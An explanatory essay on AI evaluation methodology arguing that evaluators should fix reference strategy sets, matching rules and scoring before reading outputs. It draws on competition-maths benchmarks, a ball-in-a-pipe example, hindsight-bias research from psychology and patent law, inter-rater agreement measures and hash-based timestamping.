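# Committing reference strategy sets before seeing AI outputs

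## What it means to say that an AI missed an alternative

A committed reference set is a list of ways to solve a problem that an evaluator writes down and fixes, with a date others can check, before reading any AI system's output for that problem. Evaluators need one to claim that a system missed a better way of doing something, or just a different way. Most tests of AI systems don't support such claims because they grade only the final answer, and a correct answer can come from either broad understanding or a single familiar method. Some newer tests measure how many routes to the answer a system can find.

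Competition mathematics supplies the closest real case. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, took 80 problems from American school competitions, collected the solutions that people had posted on the Art of Problem Solving site, and grouped them into 217 strategies. They then tested four models: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.2. When they asked for a single solution, every model got at least 95% of the answers right. When they asked for as many distinct strategies as possible, the models recovered between 46% and 69% of the 217. (Newer models have since replaced these four, so the percentages are a snapshot of early 2026.)

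The best of the four models missed 31% of the 217 strategies that forum members had posted and the researchers had grouped. The study doesn't support the broader claim that the model missed 31% of all the ways to solve these problems, and Yang and colleagues don't make that claim. Together, the four models also came up with 50 valid strategies that were not among the 217.

### Missed, relative to what?

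A *strategy* is a way of solving a task, described generally enough that several concrete solutions can use it. A *reference set* is the list of strategies that an evaluation counts as available for a task. A *missed alternative* is a strategy in the reference set that the system did not produce, and an *off-list strategy* is one that the system produced but the set does not contain. Whether an alternative was missed therefore always depends on a reference set, even if nobody wrote it down. An evaluator who reads a solution and thinks "it should have tried induction" is using a reference set formed at that moment.

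The idea of a missed alternative is older than language models. Roza Leikin, who studies mathematics education, distinguishes the solutions one person finds unaided, those a group finds together, and those expert mathematicians produce. *The State of South African Mathematics Education* sets out these "solution spaces". In Leikin's terms, a missed alternative is a solution in somebody else's space but not in the individual's, so what counts as missed depends on whose space is used for comparison.

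Whether an AI missed an alternative also depends on where coders draw the line between strategies. One of Yang and colleagues' problems asks how many towers eight cubes high a child can build from 2 red, 3 blue and 4 green cubes, leaving one cube out. Their list has two strategies for it. The shorter one is to notice that every eight-cube tower matches exactly one arrangement of all nine cubes, which gives 9!/(2!·3!·4!) = 1,260. The longer one is to split the problem by the colour of the leftover cube and add up the cases, which gives 280 + 420 + 560 = 1,260. GPT-5.4 used what looks like a different strategy, starting from all 3⁸ = 6,561 colourings and subtracting those that used too many cubes of some colour. The coders counted this as the longer strategy because they saw it as another form of casework. That's defensible, but a different coder could have called it a third strategy, and then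 every model that used only the first two would have missed an alternative.

Whoever writes the list therefore needs a *matching rule*, which decides whether a concrete solution is an instance of a listed strategy. Researchers do not agree on one. Yang and colleagues look for the decisive reasoning move that gives a solution its form. The instructions in *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (2026) treat two approaches as the same if they share a core mechanism and differ only in style or wording. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) uses a finer rule, which counts two solutions with the same general approach as different if they diverge in crucial intermediate steps. A finer rule makes the list longer, so there are more alternatives an AI can miss.

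"Missed" also means only that the strategy did not appear, not that the system could not have found it. When Yang and colleagues ran the same prompt again on a subset of 20 problems with 55 listed strategies, the number DeepSeek found went from 28 to 36.

The word "better" needs something more: a way of ranking strategies. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *InnoGym*, a benchmark of engineering and scientific problems, write this out explicitly. They split all possible solutions into a known set and an unknown remainder, and define the gain of a new solution *s* as

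G(s) = V(s) − V*(known),

where V measures performance and V*(known) is the best performance in the known set. A solution that breaks the task's constraints gets V = 0. They measure against the known set because for many hard tasks nobody knows the true optimum, or whether one exists. A score from this formula can show that a system beat or fell short of the best recorded solution. It can't show that the system fell short of the best solution there is.

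Sometimes this problem doesn't arise because the list is complete. *Many Solutions, One Answer* (2026) removed clues from logic-grid puzzles until exactly two, three or four solutions remained. These are answers rather than strategies, but the same principle applies: if a puzzle has three solutions and a model gives two, it missed one. *Uncovering Latent Reasoning Strategies in Language Models* (2026) generated each worked example from a strategy on its own list, so the list covers all of its data. Outside constructed datasets like these, complete lists are rare, even for something as small as a crossword clue. *CulturalCrosswords* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, accepts listed alternatives to the reference answer and warns that unlisted answers may also be correct.

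### A ball in a pipe

Suppose a ping-pong ball lies at the bottom of a narrow pipe fixed to the floor, and the solver has to get it out using the contents of a garage. Two experts separately write down the strategies they can think of, and the reference set is everything that either of them wrote. Two AI systems then get the same problem.

| Strategy | Expert one | Expert two | System A | System B |
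|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Float the ball up with water | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 2. Adhesive on the end of a rod | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 3. Vacuum hose | yes | | yes | |
| 4. Wire tongs | yes | | | |
| 5. Skewer it with sharpened wire | | yes | | |
| 6. Compressed air | | | | yes |
| 7. Cloth sling worked under the ball | | | | yes |

Strategies 1 to 5 make up the reference set. System A missed the tongs and the skewer. System B missed the tongs, the skewer, and the vacuum hose. It also produced two off-list strategies, the compressed air and the sling.

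Now suppose that expert one had been ill that day. The reference set would be strategies 1, 2 and 5, both systems would have missed only the skewer, and A's vacuum hose would be off the list. Or suppose that the evaluator had been cautious and kept only what both experts wrote. Then neither system would have missed anything. The systems' outputs are identical in all these versions. (The experts also agree on just two strategies out of five, which should make anyone doubt that five is the full number.)

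*Comparing the Performances of Apes (Gorilla gorilla, Pan troglodytes, Pongo pygmaeus)* (Hanus, Mendes and colleagues, 2011) describes an experiment in which apes had to get a peanut from the bottom of an open vertical tube, 26 cm long and 5 cm wide. They could reach it only by adding water until it floated up. In a version for children, 58% of eight-year-olds and 8% of four-year-olds solved the problem. It is clear what the other children missed, because the researchers knew the solution in advance. Orangutans in an earlier study had found it by spitting water into the tube. The researchers also ruled out other solutions by clearing the room of anything else that might serve as a tool before each ape in the first group came in. Most tasks people care about are more like working in a full garage, where many objects could serve as tools and an evaluator can't easily list every solution.

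### How the verdict can go wrong

Suppose that a jet of compressed air aimed past the ball does get underneath and blow it out. An evaluator who marks B wrong because air is not on the list has *rejected a valid off-list strategy*. Fixed lists are prone to this error, and researchers have seen it happen. In *Unveiling Fine-Grained Visual Traces* (2026), a benchmark of science problems with images, the same chain of reasoning got very different scores depending on which correct solution the researchers compared it with, so they supplied several reference solutions wherever they knew of them. *How Correct Is Your Answer?* (2026) calls valid responses that differ from the reference "alternative-correct" and ranks them equal to an exact match. For example, two people asked for three cities in Europe can both be right without naming any of the same cities.

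Qian, Ha and colleagues (2026) instead gave each of the roughly 14,000 household tasks in *CreativityBench* a single "gold" use of one part of one object. They recognise that creative tasks can have several plausible solutions, so they had a language model compare the gold use with the other options in the scene and discarded candidates where an alternative looked superior or the comparison was ambiguous. The gold use is therefore the best one available, as far as the language model's judgement goes, but the headline metric still scores a workable second-best use as a failure. Across ten models, 51% of answers picked the right object and 19% also picked the right part. Some of the answers that picked only the right object may have used another part that would have worked.

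The opposite mistake is to *credit an invalid strategy*. If the ball nearly fills the pipe, there may be no way to work the cloth sling beneath it, but an evaluator who is keen not to punish originality could still accept this plausible-sounding idea. Fluent but unworkable proposals are common enough to worry about. In *MacGyver*, Tian, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 everyday problems that call for unusual uses of objects, and human judges found 37.5% of its answers to the solvable ones infeasible. GPT-4 is long out of date, but the problem persists. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem yet still report it* (2026) includes replies that give numbers for a physical state that cannot exist, such as the residual moment for a load past the point of collapse.

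An evaluator also can't leave the question to an AI judge without checking its answers. *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports only 40% consistency when the same AI judge rated the same item three times. Creativity is a vaguer criterion than whether a sling fits down a pipe, so consistency would probably be higher here.

The list can also contain errors. The point of expert two's wire skewer might just skid off when pushed down on a hard, smooth, curved surface that is free to roll. If it does, the evaluation is *counting an unworkable strategy as missed*, and it marks both systems down for leaving out something that would have failed. Experts do make such mistakes, or at least disagree about what would work. Tian and colleagues had three people check whether each problem was solvable with the objects given, and their average agreement was 0.67 on Cohen's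 kappa, a scale that corrects for chance and on which 1 is perfect. A bad entry does more damage if an AI system does the grading. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), AI graders working with a correct model solution, or with none, were off by roughly 0.04 to 0.12 of the available marks on average. Given a false solution, they deferred to it instead of working out the physics, and were off by 0.29 to 0.60.

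The last error is an *unnoticed strategy*. There may be a good way to get the ball out that neither expert wrote down and neither system produced. Nobody can give an example, because naming the strategy would end the error. But *Beyond Accuracy* gives some idea of how much a careful list can leave out. If Yang and colleagues had tested no models, they would not have found the 50 strategies missing from their list of 217. Running more systems helps only to a point. The competition solutions are public, and Yang and colleagues note that the models may have seen them in training, so the models and the list may well miss the same strategies. An unnoticed strategy makes every system look more thorough than it is, and more careful judging can't correct this because the strategy appears in none of the outputs being judged.

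### The proposal in outline

The remaining sections examine a practice with three parts. The evaluator commits the reference set, with its matching rule, before reading any output that will count towards a score. An *adjudicator*, who may be a person or a model, then decides whether each off-list strategy is valid and distinct from those already listed, without knowing who produced it or how the ruling would change a score. Accepted and rejected strategies both go into an *addition log*, a dated record kept apart from the committed set, with the reason for each ruling.

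Committing first addresses a weakness in even careful studies. Yang and colleagues had pairs of coders build the strategy list from human solutions, and the coders agreed well (a kappa of 0.865 on the 30 problems where they overlapped). But in a small number of cases, the models' outputs revealed distinctions or equivalences the coders had missed, which the researchers reviewed and merged into the final list. Each change may have improved the list, but it also made the list depend partly on the outputs it was used to measure. People who have just read a clever solution tend to think it was obvious all along (hindsight bias). An evaluator who sees B suggest compressed air and then "remembers" that air was always an option can unintentionally make A look worse.

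Blind judging addresses the two errors about off-list strategies, though it doesn't guarantee that a ruling will be correct or generous. The separate log lets a reader compare the list before and after the outputs arrived. None of the three parts removes a bad entry, which the skewer may be. Somebody has to try it to find out, preferably before the list is final.

Freezing the list before the outputs arrive protects it from hindsight, but it also prevents evaluators from adding strategies the experts missed. If the sling works but isn't on the frozen list, B gets no credit for it. If the evaluator adds the sling, they do so when they have already seen, or could have seen, which system benefits. Evaluators will face this choice more often as systems get better at finding strategies that experts did not think of.

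## How seeing the outputs first distorts the verdict

If an evaluator reads the outputs before settling the list, hindsight bias can distort how obvious each strategy seems. The evaluator also chooses which alternatives to count after seeing what each system did, which can create or erase a miss even if they judge every individual strategy correctly.

### Back to the pipe

An evaluator who has just read about System B's cloth sling sees the lack of one in System A's answer as a lapse, since every garage has a rag. But hindsight can also help a system. An evaluator who has just read A's three methods may feel that these are the natural ways to get a ball out of a pipe, and that the wire tongs are too far-fetched to blame A for missing them.

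Choosing the alternatives afterwards needs no psychology at all. Here is how the two systems compare under five lists, assuming that all seven strategies work:

| Alternatives counted | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| The experts' five | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Water, adhesive, vacuum hose | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Water, adhesive, compressed air, sling | 2 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| All seven | 3 of 7 | 4 of 7 |
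| The experts' five, with "vacuum hose" widened to "moving air" | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

The outputs are the same throughout, but A leads on two of these lists, B leads on two, and they tie on the last. The tie comes from loosening the matching rule to count a vacuum hose and a jet of compressed air as the same strategy, which is reasonable because both use moving air to shift the ball. B's omission of the vacuum hose then no longer counts against it. Even an honest evaluator who was impressed by B's answer will probably find the reasons for a B-friendly list slightly more convincing. Judging each strategy more carefully wouldn't help, because none of the five lists contains a misjudged strategy.

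### What knowing the outcome does to people

Baruch Fischhoff measured the effect of outcome knowledge in experiments published in 1975 and reprinted in a medical journal as *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003). In one of them, students read a 150-word passage about a war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, with four possible outcomes. One group got nothing more. Four other groups also read a sentence saying which outcome had really happened, and the sentence named a different outcome for each group, so most of them read something false. Everyone then estimated how likely each outcome had been, based on the passage.

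Students who were told no outcome gave a British victory a probability of 33.8%, while those told that the British had won gave it 57.2%. In all 24 of Fischhoff's comparisons, which covered four events, participants gave an outcome a higher probability when told it had happened, by 10.8 percentage points on average. Unlikely outcomes gained the most relative to the probability they got when no outcome was reported. If the same holds for strategies, hindsight will most distort judgments of unusual ones, which an evaluator is also most likely to learn about from an output.

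Being told an outcome also changed which facts seemed to matter. The passage mentioned that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". On a seven-point scale of relevance, students who were told no outcome rated this 4.28, those told of a British victory 5.78, and those told of a Gurkha victory 4.11. Likewise, the rag may stand out among the contents of the garage to an evaluator who has already read about the sling.

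Fischhoff then asked 80 other students to answer as they would have if they hadn't known what happened. They still gave the reported outcome 9.2 points more than people who really hadn't known, which wasn't significantly less than the original 10.8. He asked another 94 to guess how other students, who didn't know the outcome, had answered, and the gap was 8.7 points. This task is close to a grader's, since a grader also has to work out what somebody without the answer could have seen.

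Replications of Fischhoff's experiments have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one success, from 2021, with 890 participants and a medium-sized effect, and two failures, from 2024 and 2025. But there is other evidence for hindsight bias, and the later work on patents found much bigger effects.

### Would anyone have thought of it?

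Patent law routinely faces this problem. An inventor can't get a US patent for something that would have been obvious, before the filing date, to a person of ordinary skill in the field. Mandel points out in *A Nonobvious Comparison* that neither Congress nor the courts have ever defined "obvious". Whoever decides whether an invention was obvious normally has the finished invention in front of them.

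Even the US Supreme Court relied on hindsight in 1966, when it had to decide whether a new arrangement of a plough's parts was obvious. The inventor's lawyers argued that the arrangement worked because it let the shank flex freely. The Court replied that a skilled person, given that fact, would "immediately see that the thing to do was what Graham did". But that fact was the insight behind the invention. Later in the same opinion, the Court warned against hindsight. The example comes from Lunney and Johnson (2012), in *Not So Obvious After All*, who think patent lawyers worry too much about hindsight.

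Gregory Mandel, a law professor, tested this effect on mock jurors in *Patently Non-Obvious* (Mandel, 2006), using two real patents. One covered printing finger positions on a baseball to teach pitches without one-on-one coaching. The other covered mixing salt into the plastic of a fishing lure to give it a salty taste. Every juror read roughly a page on the problem to be solved and the existing technology. Some then judged whether a solution would be obvious to a person of ordinary skill. Others learned what the invention was before judging whether it was obvious.

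A second study, *Patently Non-Obvious II* (Mandel, 2007), used a new scenario in two versions. In one, the existing technology included an explicit suggestion to combine the invention's components. Lunney and Johnson give the percentages for the 2006 study. The patent attorney Peter Zura gives those for the 2007 study in *Experimenting With KSR v. Teleflex* (Zura, 2006), which discusses it before its journal publication.

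| Scenario | Said "obvious" without knowing the invention | Said "obvious" knowing it |
|---|---|---|
| Baseball (2006) | 24% | 76% |
| Fishing lure (2006) | 23% | 59% |
| No suggestion to combine (2007) | 42% | 71% |
| Explicit suggestion to combine (2007) | 49% | 85% |

Mandel gave some jurors instructions that named hindsight bias and told them to guard against it, but the effect was no smaller. Jurors who knew the invention and called it obvious were more confident than those who judged without knowing it, according to *Should Obviousness in Patent Cases be Bifurcated to Avoid Hindsight Bias?* (Zura, 2006). So evaluators can't use their own confidence to check whether hindsight has biased them.

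In 2007 Mandel also tried two tests that courts use to constrain the decision. In one, jurors consider whether anything at the time would have prompted a skilled person to combine the known pieces. In the other, they work through the existing technology, how the invention differs from it, and the level of skill in the field. Neither test had a significant effect on the verdicts. The nearest equivalent in AI evaluation is a rubric that graders fill in after reading an output, and these results are a reason not to expect it to reduce the distortion much.

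Mandel's study is the closest available human evidence on grading AI systems for missed strategies, because its jurors judged solutions to practical problems, whereas Fischhoff's students judged how likely events were. A grader who has just read about the cloth sling and a juror who has just read about the marked baseball face nearly the same question of whether a competent solver should have come up with the solution, given the problem and what was already known.

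Mandel's study is an imperfect match because its jurors judged an invention rather than somebody who had failed to think of it. *When A Jury Easily Predicts the Past* (2023) covers a closer case, about whether a city was negligent for not hiring tenders as a precaution against a winter flood. Only 24% of people who didn't know what would happen said the city should hire them, while 56.9% of those who knew about the accident said it should have. An instruction meant to remove the bias failed there too.

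Mock jurors also aren't experts, and expertise seems to help a little. Zura reports that patent examiners did slightly better than judges and juries but still showed a significant bias. Tan (2022) looked at real applications, including cases in which examiners withdrew an obviousness rejection after the applicant objected. Tan argues that the risk of overestimating obviousness is greater when inventors move into less familiar areas of technology. This fits Fischhoff's finding about unlikely outcomes and, if Tan is right, makes originality harder to grade.

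### Asking about the problem first

Since jurors can't ignore the invention once they know it, Mandel proposed not telling them. Zura sets out how such a trial would run:

1. Before the trial, and without the jury present, the court settles what the problem was, which existing technology is relevant, and what a skilled person would have known.
2. The jury hears that evidence and nothing about the invention. It then decides whether *any* solution to the problem was obvious.
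3. If the answer is no, the question is closed, because a particular solution can't be obvious if no solution was.
4. If the answer is yes, the jury learns what the invention was and decides whether that was obvious. It first has to write down reasons why the inventor might not have arrived at it.

Mandel accepts that the last step may let some bias back in, because nobody can assess a specific invention without hearing what it is. Mandel later extended the idea to the Patent Office, and calls the two proposals together "the only known means for eliminating the hindsight effect". That's a strong claim, since researchers reduced the bias in at least one kind of case, a commercial lawsuit, by having the defence lawyer tell mock jurors that the other side wanted them to be "Monday morning quarterbacks", although the same approach failed for patents.

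Committing a reference set follows the same order as Mandel's trial, but the experts produce a list of specific strategies, which is more useful than a yes or no. If someone later says that any competent solver would have thought of the sling, the evaluator can check whether either expert listed it. Neither did, which is some evidence that it wasn't obvious, although two experts are too few to settle it.

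### Feasible and foreseeable

The outcome is also evidence, so, as Fischhoff acknowledges, changing your mind after learning it isn't automatically a mistake. Someone who knows of four identical wars, two of which the Gurkhas won, should put the Gurkhas' chances in the next one at 50%, and should raise that figure after hearing that they won it. Fischhoff doubted that this explained his results, but couldn't rule it out for one-off events with no correct probability.

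Lunney and Johnson make the same objection to Mandel. They say that a bias is a departure from the right answer, and that Mandel showed only that two groups of jurors gave different answers. Nobody knows what share of people ought to find the marked baseball obvious. In the actual lawsuits over the baseball and the lure, the judges split two to two, so the 76% could be closer to the right answer than the 24%.

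They also object that the wording changed, from whether *a* solution was obvious to whether *this* solution was. Small wording changes can matter a lot in surveys, but logically this one should have worked against Mandel. If the marked ball is obvious, then some solution is obvious, so the question about the ball should have gotten fewer yeses, but it got three times as many.

In Lunney and Johnson's experiments, seeing the solution did not always make it seem more obvious. They asked students about the problem of making an inexpensive toothbrush that would match the cleaning of floss and an ultrasonic brush. Among students who had not seen the solution, 48% thought a solution would be obvious, compared with 70% of those who had seen it. When a third group saw the real solution among four candidates, without being told which was real, only 38% called it obvious. The figure rose to 58% in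 a fourth group, who got the same four candidates but first had to write down how they would solve the problem themselves.

Lunney and Johnson take that 58% as a sign that hindsight merely makes up for jurors' lack of skill, because it doesn't differ significantly from 70%. But it's slightly closer to 48%, and with only fifty people in the group, the result is weak evidence either way. It does suggest that people judge obviousness differently after trying a problem themselves. Experts who write a committed set have to try the problem without seeing the answer.

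In the pipe example, an evaluator should judge separately whether the sling is *feasible* and whether it was *foreseeable*. Feasibility depends on the ball, the pipe and the cloth. If someone tries the sling and the ball comes out, it's feasible, and the evaluator should accept that evidence whenever it arrives. Reading B's description of a sling doesn't show that it works. The sling was foreseeable if a solver could have come up with it from the problem and the contents of the garage, and watching the ball come out gives almost no evidence about that.

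Other systems' outputs are some evidence of how obvious the sling was, since B found it from the same starting point as A. Evaluators can use this evidence by counting how many systems propose a sling. If nine out of ten do, the tenth has missed something most solvers find, but if only one does, the other nine have missed something rare. Either count is a better guide than the feeling of an evaluator who has just read about the sling that it was obvious.

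### Language models as judges

AI systems now do much of the grading, and hindsight may work differently in them. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, tested this in experiments published in November 2026. The models read short everyday situations, each with two possible outcomes (say, a glass falls off a table, and it either breaks or rolls away). Jhang asked for the probability of an outcome in four ways:

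- *Prediction:* the model doesn't know what happened.
- *Reconstruction with an instruction to ignore:* the model learns the outcome, and has to set it aside and say what it would have predicted.
- *Reconstruction without that instruction:* the model gets the same question about what it would have predicted, but nothing tells it to set the outcome aside.
- *Confirmation:* the model learns the outcome and then gets the original prediction question again.

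The separation matters because a model that has learned that the glass broke *should* give a high probability that it broke. Only a raised probability in the reconstructions would look like hindsight bias.

Jhang ran the main test on GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, and Gemini 3.8 Flash, with Gemini at two settings. When told to ignore the outcome, all four setups gave it a slightly lower probability on average than they had when predicting without knowing it. Fischhoff's students erred in the opposite direction, and by much more. Leaving out the instruction raised the probability by 3.9 points for Sonnet and 0.9 for Gemini at the higher setting, both less than the 5 points that Jhang had fixed in advance as the smallest effect of interest. Jhang doesn't claim to know why the models gave lower probabilities when told to ignore the outcome. The items are public, so the models may have seen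 them in training, and the wording of the reconstruction question may also have contributed.

Model judges may still be prone to hindsight bias when assessing strategies, since guessing whether a glass will break is a very different task from deciding whether a solver should have thought of a sling. Jhang also cites a 2026 study by Matsuura and colleagues in which models comparing clinical timelines shifted their judgements in a way consistent with hindsight bias. Evaluators can replace a model session that has read the outputs with a fresh one, whereas a human expert can't unread them. But the fresh session may still know the solution from training, and using one doesn't prevent after-the-fact selection if the person running it has seen the outputs and can pick which of its suggestions to count.

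No study appears to have directly measured hindsight bias in verdicts about strategies an AI missed, but the experiment would be easy to run. Two groups of graders would see System A's answer, one group would also see System B's, and both would judge whether A should have proposed a sling. Half of each group could attempt the problem before seeing any answers. For human graders, the closest guide to the likely result is Mandel's gap of 29 to 52 points, which is probably somewhat too high for experts in the field.

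## What to write down in advance, and how to prove it came first

A list of strategies isn't enough to keep hindsight out. If an evaluator commits "float the ball up with water" and a system then pours in motor oil, somebody still has to decide whether oil counts, and by then they have read the answer. A usable commitment settles such questions in advance, as far as anyone can foresee them. It has six parts:

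| What to write down | In the pipe example | What an evaluator can do later if it's missing |
|---|---|---|
| The strategies | Float the ball, adhesive on a rod, and so on | Add or drop strategies after seeing which system found them |
| The conditions under which each one works | The pipe holds liquid, and the hose fits inside it | Imagine a leaky pipe for one system and a sound one for the other |
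| Evidence that each one works with the resources given | Somebody got the ball out with the glue and rod in the garage | Keep or discard a doubtful entry, like the skewer, depending on who missed it |
| The matching rule | Any liquid counts as floating | Widen an entry to cover one system's answer, or narrow it to exclude another's |
| The scoring formula | Entries found in one run, divided by five | Pick the average or the number of runs that gives the preferred ranking |
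| The procedure for off-list strategies | Who rules on the cloth sling, and what they get to see | Give one system's odd idea a hearing and ignore another's |

Most of this takes a few lines per task. The evidence takes real work, so it's the part evaluators are most likely to skip. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *CreativeBench*, a test of creativity in programming, built many of their tasks backwards to get it. A model first wrote a program that combined ideas from different domains, a sandbox ran the program, and only then did the model write the problem that the program solves. Each of these tasks therefore comes with a solution that runs. Even so, when three experts checked 300 of the benchmark's tasks, they accepted only 89.1% as valid. (They were checking whether the tests were correct and fitted the problem description.)

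Small choices in the scoring formula can change the result a lot. Suppose one task has two listed strategies and a system finds both, while another task has eight and the system finds two. Pooling the strategies gives 4 out of 10, or 40%. Averaging the two tasks' percentages gives 62.5%. The formula also has to specify the prompt and the number of runs, since a second run can turn up strategies that the first one didn't.

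A committed plan can still change. In *PREP-Eval*, a step-by-step protocol for AI evaluations, Carro, Burnell and colleagues ask evaluators to preregister their goals, design and plan (file them before running anything), then document and justify any departure. New strategies still go into the addition log, not the committed list.

### Is oil a new strategy?

Oil and water both lift the ball by buoyancy, and both would fail if the pipe leaked at the bottom or the ball were steel. One sensible rule is that two solutions share a strategy if they move the ball by the same means and the same facts about the ball and the pipe would make both fail. Under this rule oil isn't new, and the entry should read "float the ball up with a liquid". Pouring in dry sand and tapping the pipe until the ball rises (if it does) would be new, because a small leak wouldn't matter.

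An evaluator who wants to measure resourcefulness could reasonably choose the opposite rule, since a solver who thinks of oil can manage without a tap. Either rule is fine if the evaluator picks it before learning which system used oil.

The choice affects the score even if no system ever mentions oil. Here are the same two answers as before, under four ways of dividing up the experts' list:

| Committed entries | System A | System B |
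|---|---|---|
| The original five | 3 of 5 (60%) | 2 of 5 (40%) |
| Floating split into water and oil | 3 of 6 (50%) | 2 of 6 (33%) |
| Tongs and skewer merged into "grip it with wire" | 3 of 4 (75%) | 2 of 4 (50%) |
| Adhesive, tongs and skewer merged into "tool on the end of a rod" | 3 of 3 (100%) | 2 of 3 (67%) |

A stays ahead of B throughout, but it misses anything from three strategies to none.

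Splitting an entry also gives it more weight. An expert who knows a lot about glue might list four kinds, and a system that suggests one of them would lose marks for missing the other three. One way around this is to commit both broad families and the specific methods within each, and score at both levels. It also helps to include rulings on a few borderline cases ("oil counts as floating, sand doesn't"), because a stranger must be able to apply the rule and get the same result.

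### Asking a judge

Several benchmarks decide whether a solution differs from the reference solutions by giving written criteria to a model judge. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CreativityPrism*, combine eight creativity tests, one of which asks for a new solution to a competition maths problem. Two solutions can count as different under any of five criteria:

- The methods are fundamentally different, such as algebra and geometry.
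- The intermediate steps vary significantly.
- The solutions rely on different assumptions or conditions.
- One generalises to a broader class of problems.
- One is significantly simpler or more complex.

*CLAWS* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) uses the same five criteria to label solutions, but its aim is to detect creative solutions from a model's internal attention patterns.

These criteria could support either answer in the pipe example. Oil and water are the same method, but a judge could say that oil relies on different conditions because it doesn't need a tap. Much also depends on how a judge interprets "significantly". When Hou and colleagues had three people judge 48 maths solutions, their agreement was only 0.450 on Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters. The two model judges in CLAWS agreed much better, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.741.

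The formula for kappa is

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the share of cases on which the raters agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree if each kept their own rate of yeses but handed them out at random. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

Suppose two judges each read the same 100 solutions and call 20 of them new. They agree that 16 are new and 76 are not, and each picks 4 that the other rejects, so they agree on 92% of the solutions. By chance they would agree on 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 68%. Kappa is therefore (0.92 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.75, about the same as in CLAWS.

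The matching rule also has to specify what happens when judges disagree. Kim and colleagues label a correct solution creative if *either* judge calls it new, because they worry that requiring both would overlook creative answers. In the example, the same verdicts give 24 creative solutions under their rule and 16 if both judges must call a solution new.

A kappa of 0.741 between two models also doesn't show that either model is right. Kim and colleagues didn't have people check the creativity labels, arguing that expert review of more than 46,000 solutions was impractical. Hou and colleagues tested whether their judges agreed with human annotators about as well as another human annotator would. The judges passed, but the annotators agreed only moderately with one another, which made the test easy to pass.

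It's tempting to fix a vague rule by rewriting it until the model judges agree. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tested roughly this in October 2026. They had five judges from three companies score texts with a rubric, found the clauses on which the judges disagreed most, and had a model rewrite just those. On a set of news summaries, agreement among the judges rose by 0.069 on Krippendorff's alpha, another measure that corrects for chance. Agreement with human experts showed no detectable change. (On the other two datasets, neither kind of agreement improved enough to meet the study's criteria.)

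Han and Kim conclude that disagreement among judges helps find ambiguous clauses, but that evaluators need human labels or the original instructions to decide what those clauses should mean. This probably holds for matching rules too. If five judges disagree about oil, a person should decide how the rule treats it.

Evaluators should also try the rule on made-up answers before committing it. When Han and Kim did this with 30 invented examples, they found a problem with a criterion that passes a response only if it doesn't ask the user follow-up questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly explained that a response failed because it asked such questions, then marked it as passing. A matching rule with a "not" in the wrong place could easily cause the same mistake.

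### Measuring the distance

The alternative is to compute how far apart two solutions are. Wang and colleagues do this for programs *u* and *v* with the formula

N(u, v) = [1 − cos(e_u, e_v)] + [1 − |G(u) ∩ G(v)| / |G(u) ∪ G(v)|].

In the first bracket, e_u and e_v are embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a trained model assigns to each program so that similar programs get similar numbers. The cosine is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction, so identical programs get a distance of zero. In the second bracket, G(u) is the set of all four-character sequences in the program's text, and the fraction is the share of sequences that the two programs have in common, which helps detect lightly edited copies.

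Rankings based on this measure, with programs that fail their tests scored zero, matched expert rankings fairly well on a sample (a Spearman correlation of 0.78, where 1 means the same order). Recomputing the measure also gives the same number, which isn't guaranteed with a judge.

The drawback is that text can differ for reasons unrelated to strategy. In the four-character part of the formula, "pour in water" and "pour in oil" share 5 of their 13 distinct sequences, so their distance is 0.62. "Pour in water" and "fill with water" share 3 of 19, so their distance is 0.84, even though they describe the same action. The embedding is partly meant to correct for this, and code is more regular than prose, but the problem is still a reason not to use the measure unchanged on strategies that people describe in words.

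Someone also has to choose the distance below which two solutions count as the same strategy. If they choose it after seeing the outputs, they regain the discretion that the formula seemed to remove.

In InnoGym, Zhang and colleagues also define novelty as a distance, measured from a solution to the *nearest* known one. An unworkable solution gets zero. In practice, an AI agent compares the two solutions and scores the distance, so the distance is another AI judgment. Because novelty depends on the nearest solution, adding a reference can only lower a system's novelty or leave it unchanged, and an evaluator who quietly drops one can make a system look more original. This makes it important to fix the list of references in advance.

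Both approaches need a check that the solution works, because a useless strategy like singing to the ball is very different from all five of the experts' strategies. Hou and colleagues point out this problem in one of the coding tests they include. The test counts the techniques in a program that no human solution uses, so a nonsense program would get a perfect score.

For strategies written in prose, criteria with worked examples seem the better choice, and a computed distance can flag near-copies for a second look.

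### Proving the date

Once the commitment is complete, the evaluator has to show that it came before the outputs. The simplest way is to upload it to a public registry such as AsPredicted or OSF, which timestamps the file. But if the entry is public, AI developers can read it. The list could end up in training data, or a system with web access could look it up during the test.

Another option is a version-control system such as Git, which programmers use to track changes to files. Git identifies each saved version by a code computed from its contents and history, so changing a file changes the code. A tag attaches a name to one of these versions. But the tag's date comes from the author's computer, and the author can change the clock. A tag is therefore good evidence of when the files existed only if an outsider, such as a public hosting site, received it at the time.

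A hash allows the evaluator to prove the date without revealing the list. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short code. SHA-256, the most common one, gives 64 characters. The code for "hello" starts with 2cf24dba and the code for "Hello" starts with 185f8db3, so even one capital letter changes everything. Nobody knows a practical way to work backwards from a code to an unknown file, or to find two files with the same code. The procedure is:

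1. Put the whole commitment in one file and stop editing it.
2. Add a salt, which is a long string of random characters.
3. Compute the hash of the file with the salt in it.
4. Publish the hash somewhere that records the date independently, such as a registry.
5. Run the AI systems and score their outputs.
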